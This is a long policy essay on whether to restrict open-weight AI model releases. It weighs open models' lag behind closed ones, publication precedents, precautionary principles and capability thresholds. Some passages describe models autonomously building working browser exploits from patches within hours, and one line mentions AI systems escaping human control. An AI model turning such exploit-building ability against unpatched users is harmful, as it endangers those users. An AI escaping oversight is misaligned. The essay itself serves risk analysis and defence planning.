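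All these figures give the age of open models' current abilities, but defenders need to know when open models will match today's best closed ones. AISI warned in its July analysis that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models at hacking.

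Part of the gap soon closed. By late September, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model able to do so. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could use those months to find and fix flaws.

There is less evidence about biology. The Next Web reported that the SaferAI tests put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks as well as hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites an August 2025 study which found that models able to run on a home graphics card match the best AI within a year or less. An ability that only a few companies have today might therefore reach anyone with a rented server in about half a year, and anyone with a gaming computer some months later.

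The companies may get more notice than this because, as Raschka points out, they may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The public and most governments would not know unless the companies told them.

### When publication helps defenders

Whether five months is enough depends on how long a defence takes. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework is about publishing AI research papers, but it also applies to releasing model weights. In it, attackers gain little from a publication if they would have learned the same thing anyway or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain if they learn something new, an effective defence exists, and they can get it to the people who need it.

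Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A state weapons laboratory may be above this zone and a complete beginner below it. Most of the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial were evidently still below it with AI, since so few finished the sequence. A more capable model does more to apply the knowledge, so it should bring less skilled people into the zone.

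The table gives Shevlane and Dafoe's main examples of how defences differ.

| Published knowledge | Available defence | How the defence spreads |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software | A patch, often ready within weeks, that removes the flaw | Automatic updates |
| How to copy a building's master key | Replacing the master-key system | By hand, one building at a time |
| How to make a new virus | A vaccine or treatment, for some viruses only | Slowly, if one exists |
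| How to enrich uranium | Nothing adequate against a nuclear bomb | Does not apply |

They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would often do more to help misuse than to prevent it, and that this would happen more often than it does with publishing software flaws. Their main reason was that AI can exploit ordinary social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a voice. They considered only effects on security, so other benefits could still justify publication.

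AI has since made software harder to defend too. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can use it against everyone who has not yet updated. Attackers used to need time to turn a patch into a working attack. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models 18 recent Firefox fixes. One of them, Mythos Preview, built its first working attack in just under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. The median time between a fix becoming public and the release of the updated browser was 19 days.

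Ament and colleagues showed that an open model could do similar work on a browser that has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Both experiments took place under controlled conditions, and Xiao and colleagues attacked only the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, so a criminal would have more to do.

Defenders can respond by patching faster. According to Xiao and colleagues, Mozilla has moved its small Firefox updates from monthly to roughly weekly. AI also helps Mozilla find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks, and Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users in a single release. Medical devices and industrial control systems are harder to protect because many can be updated only during fixed maintenance periods.

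Vaccines cannot reach people automatically, as software updates reach computers. If infections double every week, 100 cases become 1.6 million in 14 weeks, but Amodei expects a defence against an engineered virus to take years even in the best case. Defenders may not know which virus to prepare for until people fall ill, in which case they cannot use the lag to make the vaccine in advance. AI may help scientists design vaccines sooner, but people still have to test, manufacture and deliver them.

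A critic could fairly reply that an attacker also faces slow physical work, as the laboratory trial showed. But the attacker has to succeed only once, while a vaccine has to reach a large part of the world's population. The critic's point is stronger for defences that don't depend on knowing which virus an attacker will choose. For example, a few months' warning might be enough for DNA companies to start screening their orders more carefully.

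Withholding weights also affects who can defend themselves. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's argument that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools without depending on a handful of companies for access. In software, a period of restricted access followed by open release could serve both large and small defenders. Large defenders would have time to fix the most important flaws, and smaller ones would get the model later. Z.ai's two-week delay was a very short version of this. The same plan would work poorly for a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus, because the restricted period might have to last for years.

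### Where the combination matters

Scale, generality or irreversibility alone is not enough to justify treating open models differently. Search engines have scale and generality, printed books are permanent, and society accepts both. Only open models have all three features, but a critic can object that almost any product looks unique if someone lists enough of its features. Supporters of restricting release therefore have to explain why this combination calls for a different response.

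Scale, generality and irreversibility together are a reasonable basis for treating open AI models differently, because each makes the others more dangerous. An editor can read a textbook before publication, and its readers still have to do all the work themselves. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous ability, the company can block the requests or withdraw the model. With an open model, testers may miss the ability, many people can use it at once, and the developer cannot take the model back.

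Generality matters least to this explanation. A free tool that could only design pandemic viruses would be worse than a general model with the same ability, because it would have almost no benefits to offset the danger.

The combination of scale, generality and irreversibility also matters only if the model is capable enough, because a weak model with all three features can add only about as much harm as a textbook. Llama 2 could answer questions on almost any subject in 2023, anyone could run many copies, and Meta could not recall it. Yet even Seger and colleagues did not propose withholding the models of that year.

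GLM-5.3 can build a working attack on a browser for $1,000, which no book can do, so the comparison with books probably no longer holds for hacking. Its release was not necessarily a mistake, because defenders can use the same model and can often patch the flaws within weeks. But this ability strengthens the case for giving defenders several months with such a model before anyone publishes the weights.

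In biology, the comparison would no longer hold if a model could reliably help people with some training through the laboratory stages where they now fail. The 2025 trial did not find that models helped beginners that much, but it tested much weaker models than those of late 2026. If an open model reached that level, the few months by which open models usually trail closed ones would be far too short to prepare a vaccine.

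## Where societies have already restricted dangerous knowledge

The objection that an argument proves too much works only if the argument implies something plainly false. It would be absurd to ban virology textbooks, but not to keep hydrogen bomb designs secret, as governments have done since they first had them. Supporters of restrictions therefore reply that critics wrongly assume all knowledge is freely available.

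How much this reply achieves depends on what societies have actually restricted, on what grounds, and whether the restrictions lasted.

### Bostrom's information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission in a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared physicist needs. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. People who want to do harm have many methods to consider, and repeatedly discussing the most promising one shortens their search.

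A model can create all of these hazards, because it can supply data, generate ideas and identify which of many public methods is worth trying. But a virology textbook is also an information hazard by this definition, so calling a model one does not answer the parity argument. Bostrom catalogued the ways knowledge can do harm. He did not compare those harms with the benefits or try to answer the parity argument.

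Bostrom also warned that clumsy secrecy can backfire. *Spycatcher*, a memoir by a former British intelligence officer that Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A more serious example began in 1940, when American physicists agreed to withhold their papers on nuclear fission. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. The same secrecy may have helped against Germany, where physicists wrongly ruled out graphite for a reactor while Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard withheld their better measurements, though historians disagree about how much that mattered.

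### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, asked the Department of Energy to check the accuracy of an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials asked the magazine to remove the technical passages, the editors refused, and the government sued. On 26 March a federal judge, Robert Warren, issued a preliminary injunction that barred the magazine from publishing those passages until the case was over.

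In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin included a version of the ruin argument among his reasons. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but someone could later correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this the disparity of risk and gave no probability for the annihilation.

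On its own, this reasoning would justify suppressing a physics textbook. Warren avoided that result by making findings that would not apply to a textbook. He found that the article contained non-public concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb. He did not think anyone could build one in a basement, but he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. He also thought the public could debate nuclear secrecy well without the technical details, so removing them would do little harm. In effect, he estimated the marginal risk of publication and compared it with the benefits.

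The magazine argued that all of Morland's information was already available to a diligent reader. Warren answered that an author needs skill to pick out the relevant facts and ask the right questions, so the article could be dangerous even if some of its parts were public. Supporters of restrictions on AI could say the same about a model that selects and assembles facts for its user, although a good textbook also selects and assembles facts.

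The order lasted about six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter on the same subject by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, and the government dropped its case before an appeals court could rule. The Progressive ran the article as its cover story in November 1979. The lawsuit had made the article famous and created new secrets. According to a newspaper report of the time, *H-BOMB SCIENTISTS SUSPECTED OF LEAKS*, government lawyers said some of the material they had filed privately with the court was more sensitive than the article.

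The case is therefore a weak precedent for stopping a publication. But the law behind it, the Atomic Energy Act, still covers data on nuclear weapons design, and few people want Congress to repeal that part.

### Publishing the sequences of deadly viruses

The Federation of American Scientists warned Warren that research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish. Biologists who faced such cases mostly published their findings.

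Smallpox is the critics' best example. It killed about three in ten of the people it infected, and most people alive today have never had the vaccine. Scientists nevertheless published its complete genome in the 1990s, where anyone can download it, and no known attack has followed. Governments restricted the virus itself instead. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep it, and the World Health Organization forbids anyone else to hold more than a fifth of its genome as physical DNA. Under American law, a person who makes the virus without authority faces at least 25 years in prison.

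In 2005 American scientists published the last parts of the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed perhaps 50 million people, and another team described how it had rebuilt the live virus. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, had reviewed the work beforehand and supported publication. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy called the decision to publish extremely foolish. Supporters replied that the work would help scientists recognise dangerous new strains and design drugs against them.

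In December 2011 the board took a different view and asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions of two H5N1 bird flu studies without the methods or the exact mutations. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but hardly ever spread from person to person. The board's request amounted to removing a data hazard while accepting an idea hazard.

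This compromise soon proved hard to carry out, because public health laboratories wanted to know the mutations so they could look for them in wild birds, and nobody had a system for sharing the details with some scientists but not others. In March 2012 the board considered revised papers and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June. The Dutch government had also required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*, and it granted one.

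Journals again had to decide whether to publish dangerous research after a Canadian team built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA bought by mail for about $100,000. The researchers wanted a safer smallpox vaccine, but critics pointed out that a similar approach might recreate smallpox. Two journals turned the paper down, and *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018 after its committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. By then the team's success had been in the news for months, so withholding the paper would have kept only the details secret.

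These cases favour the critics, since experts reviewed dangerous biological information and usually decided to release it. But the experts weighed the risks in each case, and six members of the board still wanted to hold back part of Fouchier's paper. Even people who strongly favour open science have accepted that some papers need review before publication. It is also too early to say that publication did no harm, since a published genome can become more dangerous over time.

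### Bomb recipes and the part that intent plays

After a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in April 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute bomb-making information with the intent that someone use it to commit a crime, or with the knowledge that someone likely would. The Senate approved the proposal unanimously, but House and Senate negotiators replaced it with a request for a study.

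The U.S. Department of Justice (1997) found that anyone could easily get bomb-making instructions. A quick search of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications devoted to them, and a single website offered more than 110 texts. Manuals for road builders and farmers contained information just as useful to a bomber. One suspect in Kansas had copied a device from a *Reader's Digest* article about the hunt for a murderer.

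The *Reader's Digest* case is useful to critics because the harm was real, yet nobody proposed banning the magazine. A rule based only on content would have been hard to write, because any description broad enough to cover the underground manuals would probably have covered the farming guide too.

The department concluded that the First Amendment's protection of free speech ruled out a general ban. It thought the government could punish someone who spreads instructions intending to help a crime, or who gives them to a particular person knowing that person plans one. In 1999 Congress passed a law along these lines, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p). The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* explains that the law covers instructions for explosives and weapons of mass destruction, but only if the offender intends to help a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient plans one.

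Intent also mattered in a lawsuit over *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual for contract killers. James Perry used it to prepare for three murders in 1993, and the victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, Paladin conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book, so that the court would have to decide only whether the First Amendment protected it anyway. The trial judge ruled that it did, because the book taught murder without inciting anyone to commit it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit disagreed in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997) and let the case go to trial. The judges relied heavily on Paladin's concession, but also thought the book was so narrow that a jury could conclude it was aimed only at criminals. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book, though copies remained online.

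A test of intent separates a murder manual from a chemistry textbook regardless of which is more useful to a murderer. The parity argument therefore does not apply to it, but the test is a poor basis for restricting open weights, because a company that publishes a model for everyone does not intend an attack and does not know which user might plan one. Section 842(p) would cover someone who retrained the model to design weapons and gave it to a known terrorist, but not the company that released it. Congress applies the same test even to biological weapons, so the size of the possible harm has not persuaded it to drop the test.

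Other laws don't require proof of harmful intent. Warren accepted that Morland and his editors wanted to reduce the danger of nuclear war, but the Atomic Energy Act required only "reason to believe" that the information would injure the United States or help a foreign country. Under Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, a person who collects information likely to be useful to a terrorist commits a crime unless they have a reasonable excuse, whatever they intended. Such a rule can lead to the prosecution of people who meant no harm. In 2017 a jury cleared a student whom prosecutors had charged over a copy of part of *The Anarchist Cookbook*, which he said he had printed for a role-playing game at university.

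### The retreat on encryption

For most of the 1990s, the United States put strong encryption software on the same export list as weapons, because its intelligence agencies wanted to be able to read foreign messages. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could freely export a textbook containing the source code of several encryption programs. It then refused to let him export a floppy disk with the same code, even though anyone with the book could type the code into a computer.

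The rules also hurt American companies, which had to sell weaker products abroad while foreign programmers wrote strong ones. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was protected speech, although it later withdrew the ruling to hear the case again. The government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000, but some software continued to support the weak encryption designed for export. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many websites and browsers to use it.

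Encryption is the closest of these precedents to open weights. It is a general-purpose technology with many legitimate users, people can copy it for free, and a limit in one country does little if developers elsewhere publish equivalents. Chinese companies now release the strongest open models, so American limits would have the same weakness.

Encryption is an imperfect comparison for AI models, however. Governments worried about encryption because it hid messages, and no single copy could help start a pandemic. A few good programmers could write encryption software from published mathematics, but only a small number of companies can afford to train a leading model. An agreement among those companies' governments to restrict the models would be difficult, though less hopeless than an agreement to stop everyone from writing encryption software.

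### Current American rules on experiments and DNA

In July 2026 the Trump administration announced an end to federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or contagious. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November. The policy states that the benefits of some research do not outweigh its risks and that nobody should do it under any circumstances. For now the policy covers only federally supported work, though officials will consider rules for private laboratories.

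*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, describes seven kinds of research banned under new US rules. They include helping a pathogen evade the immune system, reviving extinct pathogens such as the 1918 virus, and creating "mirror life", microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules. The US government will therefore no longer fund a reconstruction of the 1918 virus like the one it supported in 2005, but the virus's genetic sequence remains public.

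The policy also shows how a rule meant to prevent catastrophes can restrict ordinary science. The 40 projects that officials paused in 2025 will stay paused. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter regulation, said the policy could be too loose or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. The American Society for Microbiology argued in CIDRAP's report that banning this research could leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. An equally vague rule for AI models would probably cause similar problems.

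The rules for synthetic DNA are more specific. In 2024 OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) encouraged companies that make DNA to check their orders. A new policy of 5 November 2026 replaced it, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what has changed:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers.
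- Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a genetic sequence, for links to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
- Machines that print DNA in a laboratory must refuse jobs that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Violations can cost a researcher or institution its federal funding for up to five years.

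The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover private buyers, though two bills in Congress might lead to a law that does. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, describes other gaps. The biologist Kevin Esvelt worries that attackers could avoid the check by using shorter pieces of DNA, and the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall points out that the policy does not cover machines already in laboratories. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could still spread abroad because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

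The two policies restrict what the government funds and what its researchers can buy, but they don't stop anyone from publishing or reading a genome. This is close to what Howard and Zuckerberg recommended for AI. The approach works less well against hacking, because a hacker doesn't need to order anything comparable to DNA. Even in biology, it is incomplete until the rules cover private buyers and other countries.

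### What the precedents support

The table compares how broad the restrictions were, whether they depended on intent, and how long they lasted.

| Case | What the restriction covered | Role of intent | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb article | Technical passages in one article | "Reason to believe" in harm was enough | Six months |
| H5N1 papers | Methods and mutations in two papers | None | About three months, as advice |
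| Smallpox | The virus and its physical DNA, but not the published genome | None needed for unauthorised possession | Still in force |
| Section 842(p) | Instructions for weapons | Essential | Since 1999 |
| *Hit Man* | One book | Central to the lawsuit | Publisher withdrew it in 1999 |
| Encryption | Exports of a whole class of software | None | Mostly ended in 2000 |

Most of these restrictions applied to particular passages, materials or intentions. The broadest, on encryption, is also the one the government most clearly abandoned. Secrecy may succeed more often than these cases suggest, because leaked secrets become famous while the public may never hear about those that were kept. But it is hard to find a democracy that has kept a widely useful body of knowledge from the public for long because a small part of it was dangerous.

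The false-baseline reply therefore succeeds only in part. It shows that a rule can restrict some knowledge without being absurd. There are good precedents for withholding a file that contains a tested design for a pandemic virus, whether the file is a document or a small AI model built to produce such designs. Those precedents do not show that a government may withhold a model that also writes software, translates Māori and helps doctors.

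Recent policy work often separates these cases. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) makes separate recommendations for general-purpose models, biological data, specialised biological AI tools and DNA synthesis. A limit on hazardous biological data would resemble what the board asked of the H5N1 teams. The equivalent for a general-purpose model would be to release it without the dangerous ability, for example by leaving certain data out of its training.

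The precedents are less helpful if nobody can remove a dangerous ability from a model. Suppose an encyclopedia contained a working bomb design that the printer could not take out. A government might reasonably stop its sale, especially if people could still consult it in a library where the staff guarded that page. A closed model is somewhat like that library, so withholding a model's weights takes less from the public than suppressing a book. But whoever runs a closed model can see what everyone uses it for and can cut off access, and many supporters of open weights object to that control.

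The usual practice for disclosing software flaws is a better guide to hacking risks than the hydrogen bomb case. Security researchers who find a flaw commonly give the software's maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. They set a deadline because users eventually need to know about the flaw. This is a precedent for giving defenders early access to a model that is good at finding flaws, but not for keeping its weights private forever.

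## Where a principled line could be drawn

Most of the restrictions on nuclear, biological and cryptographic knowledge began with a decision about one particular thing. A government that wants to treat new AI models consistently needs a rule it can state in advance. It should also be able to state the rule without mentioning AI, because a rule that condemns models merely for being models is special pleading. Four cases show how well each candidate rule does:

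- an undergraduate virology textbook
- a search engine without built-in AI
- a paper with the full method for making a pathogen more transmissible, like the H5N1 papers
- an open model that, according to trials, significantly helps novices make a pandemic virus compared with web search

The model is hypothetical, since the 2025 laboratory trial found no effect of that kind. To avoid proving too much, a rule has to allow the textbook and the search engine, but to remain a restriction it also has to block the model if it is dangerous enough. Experts disagreed about the H5N1 papers, so a rule may reasonably allow or ban the paper.

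### Why strong precaution forbids everything

The precautionary principle is a family of rules about acting against a serious possible harm without waiting for proof. The mildest versions are hard to dispute. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, goes further by calling for precautions against any activity that threatens health or the environment, and by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes it.

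According to *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004), the philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the principle: a damage condition that describes the harm, a knowledge condition that sets how much evidence must connect the activity to the harm, and a remedy that states what to do. In the version Manson called the catastrophe principle, the harm is catastrophic, and the knowledge condition is met if nobody can rule out that the activity would cause it. The argument that nobody should publish a model's weights because a release might contribute to a pandemic has this form.

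Manson objected that nobody can rule out the remedy itself causing a catastrophe. Pascal's wager faces the same problem, because some other possible god might punish the belief it recommends. Withholding the model might concentrate power enough to start a war. Suppressing the paper might stop a health laboratory from recognising a dangerous strain in time. Without the textbook or the search engine, a doctor might miss a fact needed to stop an outbreak. The catastrophe principle therefore forbids both publishing and suppressing each of the four.

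Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, made the same complaint about strong precaution in general, saying it "leads in no direction at all". He thought it seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and miss others. They notice losses more than missed gains and fear unfamiliar risks more than familiar ones, even when the familiar ones are larger. Someone who worries about a new model but not about virology textbooks may have good reasons, or may simply be more familiar with textbooks.

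The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the reply that Sunstein attacked a straw man, because most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. This reply is fair, but anyone who compares the two dangers is already weighing risks.

*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends strong precaution as a burden-of-proof rule that makes companies research the risks of their products. The rule's effect depends on what counts as proof. If a developer must show that a catastrophe is practically impossible, the textbook's publisher could not meet the standard either. If passing an agreed set of tests is enough, the principle amounts to mandatory testing.

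### Saving precaution for the worst cases

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to limit precaution to cases where it clearly makes sense. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose option A brings you either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, B looks like the sensible choice. Gardiner borrowed most of his conditions for using maximin from the philosopher John Rawls:

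1. Nobody has reliable probabilities.
2. The people choosing care little about what they could gain by taking the risk.
3. The rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

The textbook and the search engine fail the second condition, because medicine and ordinary life would lose a great deal without them. Whether the model meets it depends on what people would lose if the developer kept the weights and sold access instead. A shop that wants a customer-service chatbot might lose little, but a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside server might be unable to use the model at all. The paper is a similar case, because most readers would not miss the methods but laboratories that monitor wild birds might.

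Sunstein's later *'We simply do not know'* objects that this second condition usually fails in real disputes. Eliminating the worst outcomes of AI would also eliminate large gains in health, safety and income. A society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability could also spend everything on the first and have nothing left for more likely dangers that are very bad but not catastrophic. Sunstein still thinks strong precautions are reasonable when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and the precautions do not cost too much. Sunstein's earlier *Laws of Fear* had kept a narrow Anti-Catastrophe Principle for the most serious risks. A Lawfare article calls AI a prime example of a technology that needs a maximin approach, but the size of AI's possible gains makes Gardiner's second condition hard to meet.

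In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues would reserve precaution for harm that spreads through a whole system and ends in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction, and they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local. They treat ruin as an infinite loss, so any nonzero chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. They also argue that someone who keeps taking a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin will eventually be ruined.

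The objection to the mugger's offer to Pascal also applies to the infinite loss. The argument from repetition fails if the risk falls fast enough. For example, if better defences halve a 1 in 10,000 risk with each release, the total risk stays below 1 in 5,000 however many releases follow.

This rule treats the textbook and the model alike when the feared event is the same pandemic. If an engineered pandemic counts as ruin, the rule forbids both, because each adds some chance of it and no benefit can excuse that. The rule doesn't apply to either if the pandemic falls short of ruin because humanity would recover. Taleb and colleagues do treat some risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. But they reject an uneventful past as evidence against ruin, so a few decades of harmless textbooks would probably not convince them that the textbook's risk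 is practically zero.

Ruin is also hard to recognise in advance. Taleb and colleagues wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops. Gardiner also used these crops as an example, but by 2024 Sunstein thought the example looked badly out of date.

A rule about ruin works better for dangers that books do not pose, such as AI systems escaping human control. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recalls that some Manhattan Project physicists were unsure whether the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them examined the question and judged it very unlikely but called for further work, and the test went ahead. People could see that this test needed checking first without deciding what to do about physics textbooks.

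### How much risk other industries may impose

Regulators of dangerous industries have had to set limits on risk. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's annual risk of death from any one plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, operators generally have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

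Greenblatt's basic calculation gave 30,000 expected deaths a year from open models. Among 8 billion people, that is an annual risk of about 4 in a million per person. His full estimate of 100,000 deaths comes to 12.5 in a million, and Righetti's estimate of 12,000 extra deaths comes to 1.5 in a million. All three fall in the middle band, where a reactor may run if its owner keeps working on safety. The comparison is rough because these estimates cover the whole practice of releasing open models, while the British limit covers one plant.

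But an average risk per person is the same whether people die one at a time or all at once. Many regulators therefore set a second limit on an F-N diagram, which plots the frequency of accidents (F) against the number of deaths (N). TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* explains that a steep line builds in extra aversion to accidents that kill many people. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, sets one point on such a line. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000.

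The table extends that point from industrial accidents to far larger disasters. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes the highest tolerable chance ten times smaller in the middle column and a hundred times smaller in the last column.

| Deaths in one event | Highest yearly chance, proportional line | Highest yearly chance, steeper line |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
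| 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 200 trillion |
| 30 million | 1 in 3 billion | 1 in 1.8 quadrillion |

Greenblatt's 0.1% yearly chance of a pandemic with 30 million deaths is 3 million times the limit on the gentler line, so it looks tolerable by one industrial standard and far too high by another. The difference comes from a society's moral judgement about how much worse 30 million deaths are in one event than spread over many years.

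The extended line would also rule out ordinary knowledge. Suppose a virology textbook adds a 1 in 1 billion yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. One such book would be exactly at the limit, and two would exceed it. Web search surely adds more risk than that. An industrial regulator can use a limit that ignores benefits because the owner of a plant can usually add a safety system or store less of the chemical, but nobody can make knowledge of virology safe in these ways.

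Engineers are also wary of using such tiny probabilities. A US Army Corps of Engineers rule for levees, USACE (2019), calls for close scrutiny when a breach would kill 1,000 or more people on average and its estimated yearly chance is 1 in a million or less. It does so because methods for estimating such low probabilities have limitations. The limit for a pandemic with 30 million deaths would be about 3,000 times lower.

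A simpler approach is to set a probability floor and ignore any risk below it. Häggström would accept a 1 in 10^30 chance that a new model ends civilisation, but notes that even a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If 35 releases each carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct by the end.

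The philosopher Vredenburgh finds the same difficulty in the precautionary principle. The risk from one slightly better model may be too small to require caution, while the combined risk from all such models is large enough, and the principle does not determine which risk to consider. A fair way to settle this is to use the same scope for risks, benefits and comparisons. Anyone who adds up the risks of all open models should also add up their benefits, and should compare those models with all published virology instead of one textbook. The cost-benefit rule can do this, though its result depends on how accurate the estimates are.

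### Thresholds for what a model can do

AI developers mostly avoid estimating these probabilities by using capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that the thresholds take the place of an explicit decision about how much risk is acceptable. A threshold is easier to check because trials can measure what people achieve with a model, while nobody can measure how many terrorists will try to use it.

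*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the threshold if its expert-level, interactive instruction gives "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" and would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. The paper gives the company 7% for setting a risk tolerance and recommends that the company state the most risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

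This definition separates the textbook from the dangerous model. The textbook is part of the public research that a model has to improve on, and reading it does not enable a non-expert to reliably make a weapon. Web search is also part of that baseline. Search engines would not have counted as dangerous even when they were new and the alternative was a library, because they helped novices without bringing them close to a working weapon.

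The verdicts stay the same without the word "interactive", which might look like special pleading because it excludes books by definition. Without that word, a printed manual that enabled novices to reliably make a pandemic virus would also cross the threshold, and most people who want to restrict models would gladly restrict that manual.

This threshold would allow the pathogen paper, because the paper mainly helps people who already have a laboratory and years of training. That may be the wrong result, since those readers are the most able to use it. A complete rule would need a second threshold for help to experts, which could restrict much legitimate science.

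The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that developers use inconsistent baselines. OpenAI released gpt-oss after judging that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call this baseline a moving target. As new releases raise it, small increases in risk can add up without any model failing the test.

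Always comparing new models with a permanent baseline, the internet without AI, stops this drift. But once one dangerous model is public, this rule would also block later models that add almost no further risk. A government could use the permanent baseline to decide which models to examine, then compare those with current open models to estimate how much good a restriction would still do.

Supporters and critics of restrictions hold similar views on testing. Amodei's July statement for Anthropic asked for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models and pointed to industry proposals that would exempt weaker ones, such as those from startups and universities. The 2025 essay in AI Frontiers opposes restrictions based on speculative risks but allows for mandatory outside evaluation before release, if necessary. It also proposes that developers share the findings with government institutes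 and document a considered decision. Amodei would let the government block a model that fails, while the essay proposes leaving the release decision to the developer.

Textbooks don't need this kind of testing because an editor can read them, but testers have to try a model out, much as companies have to run trials of a new medicine.

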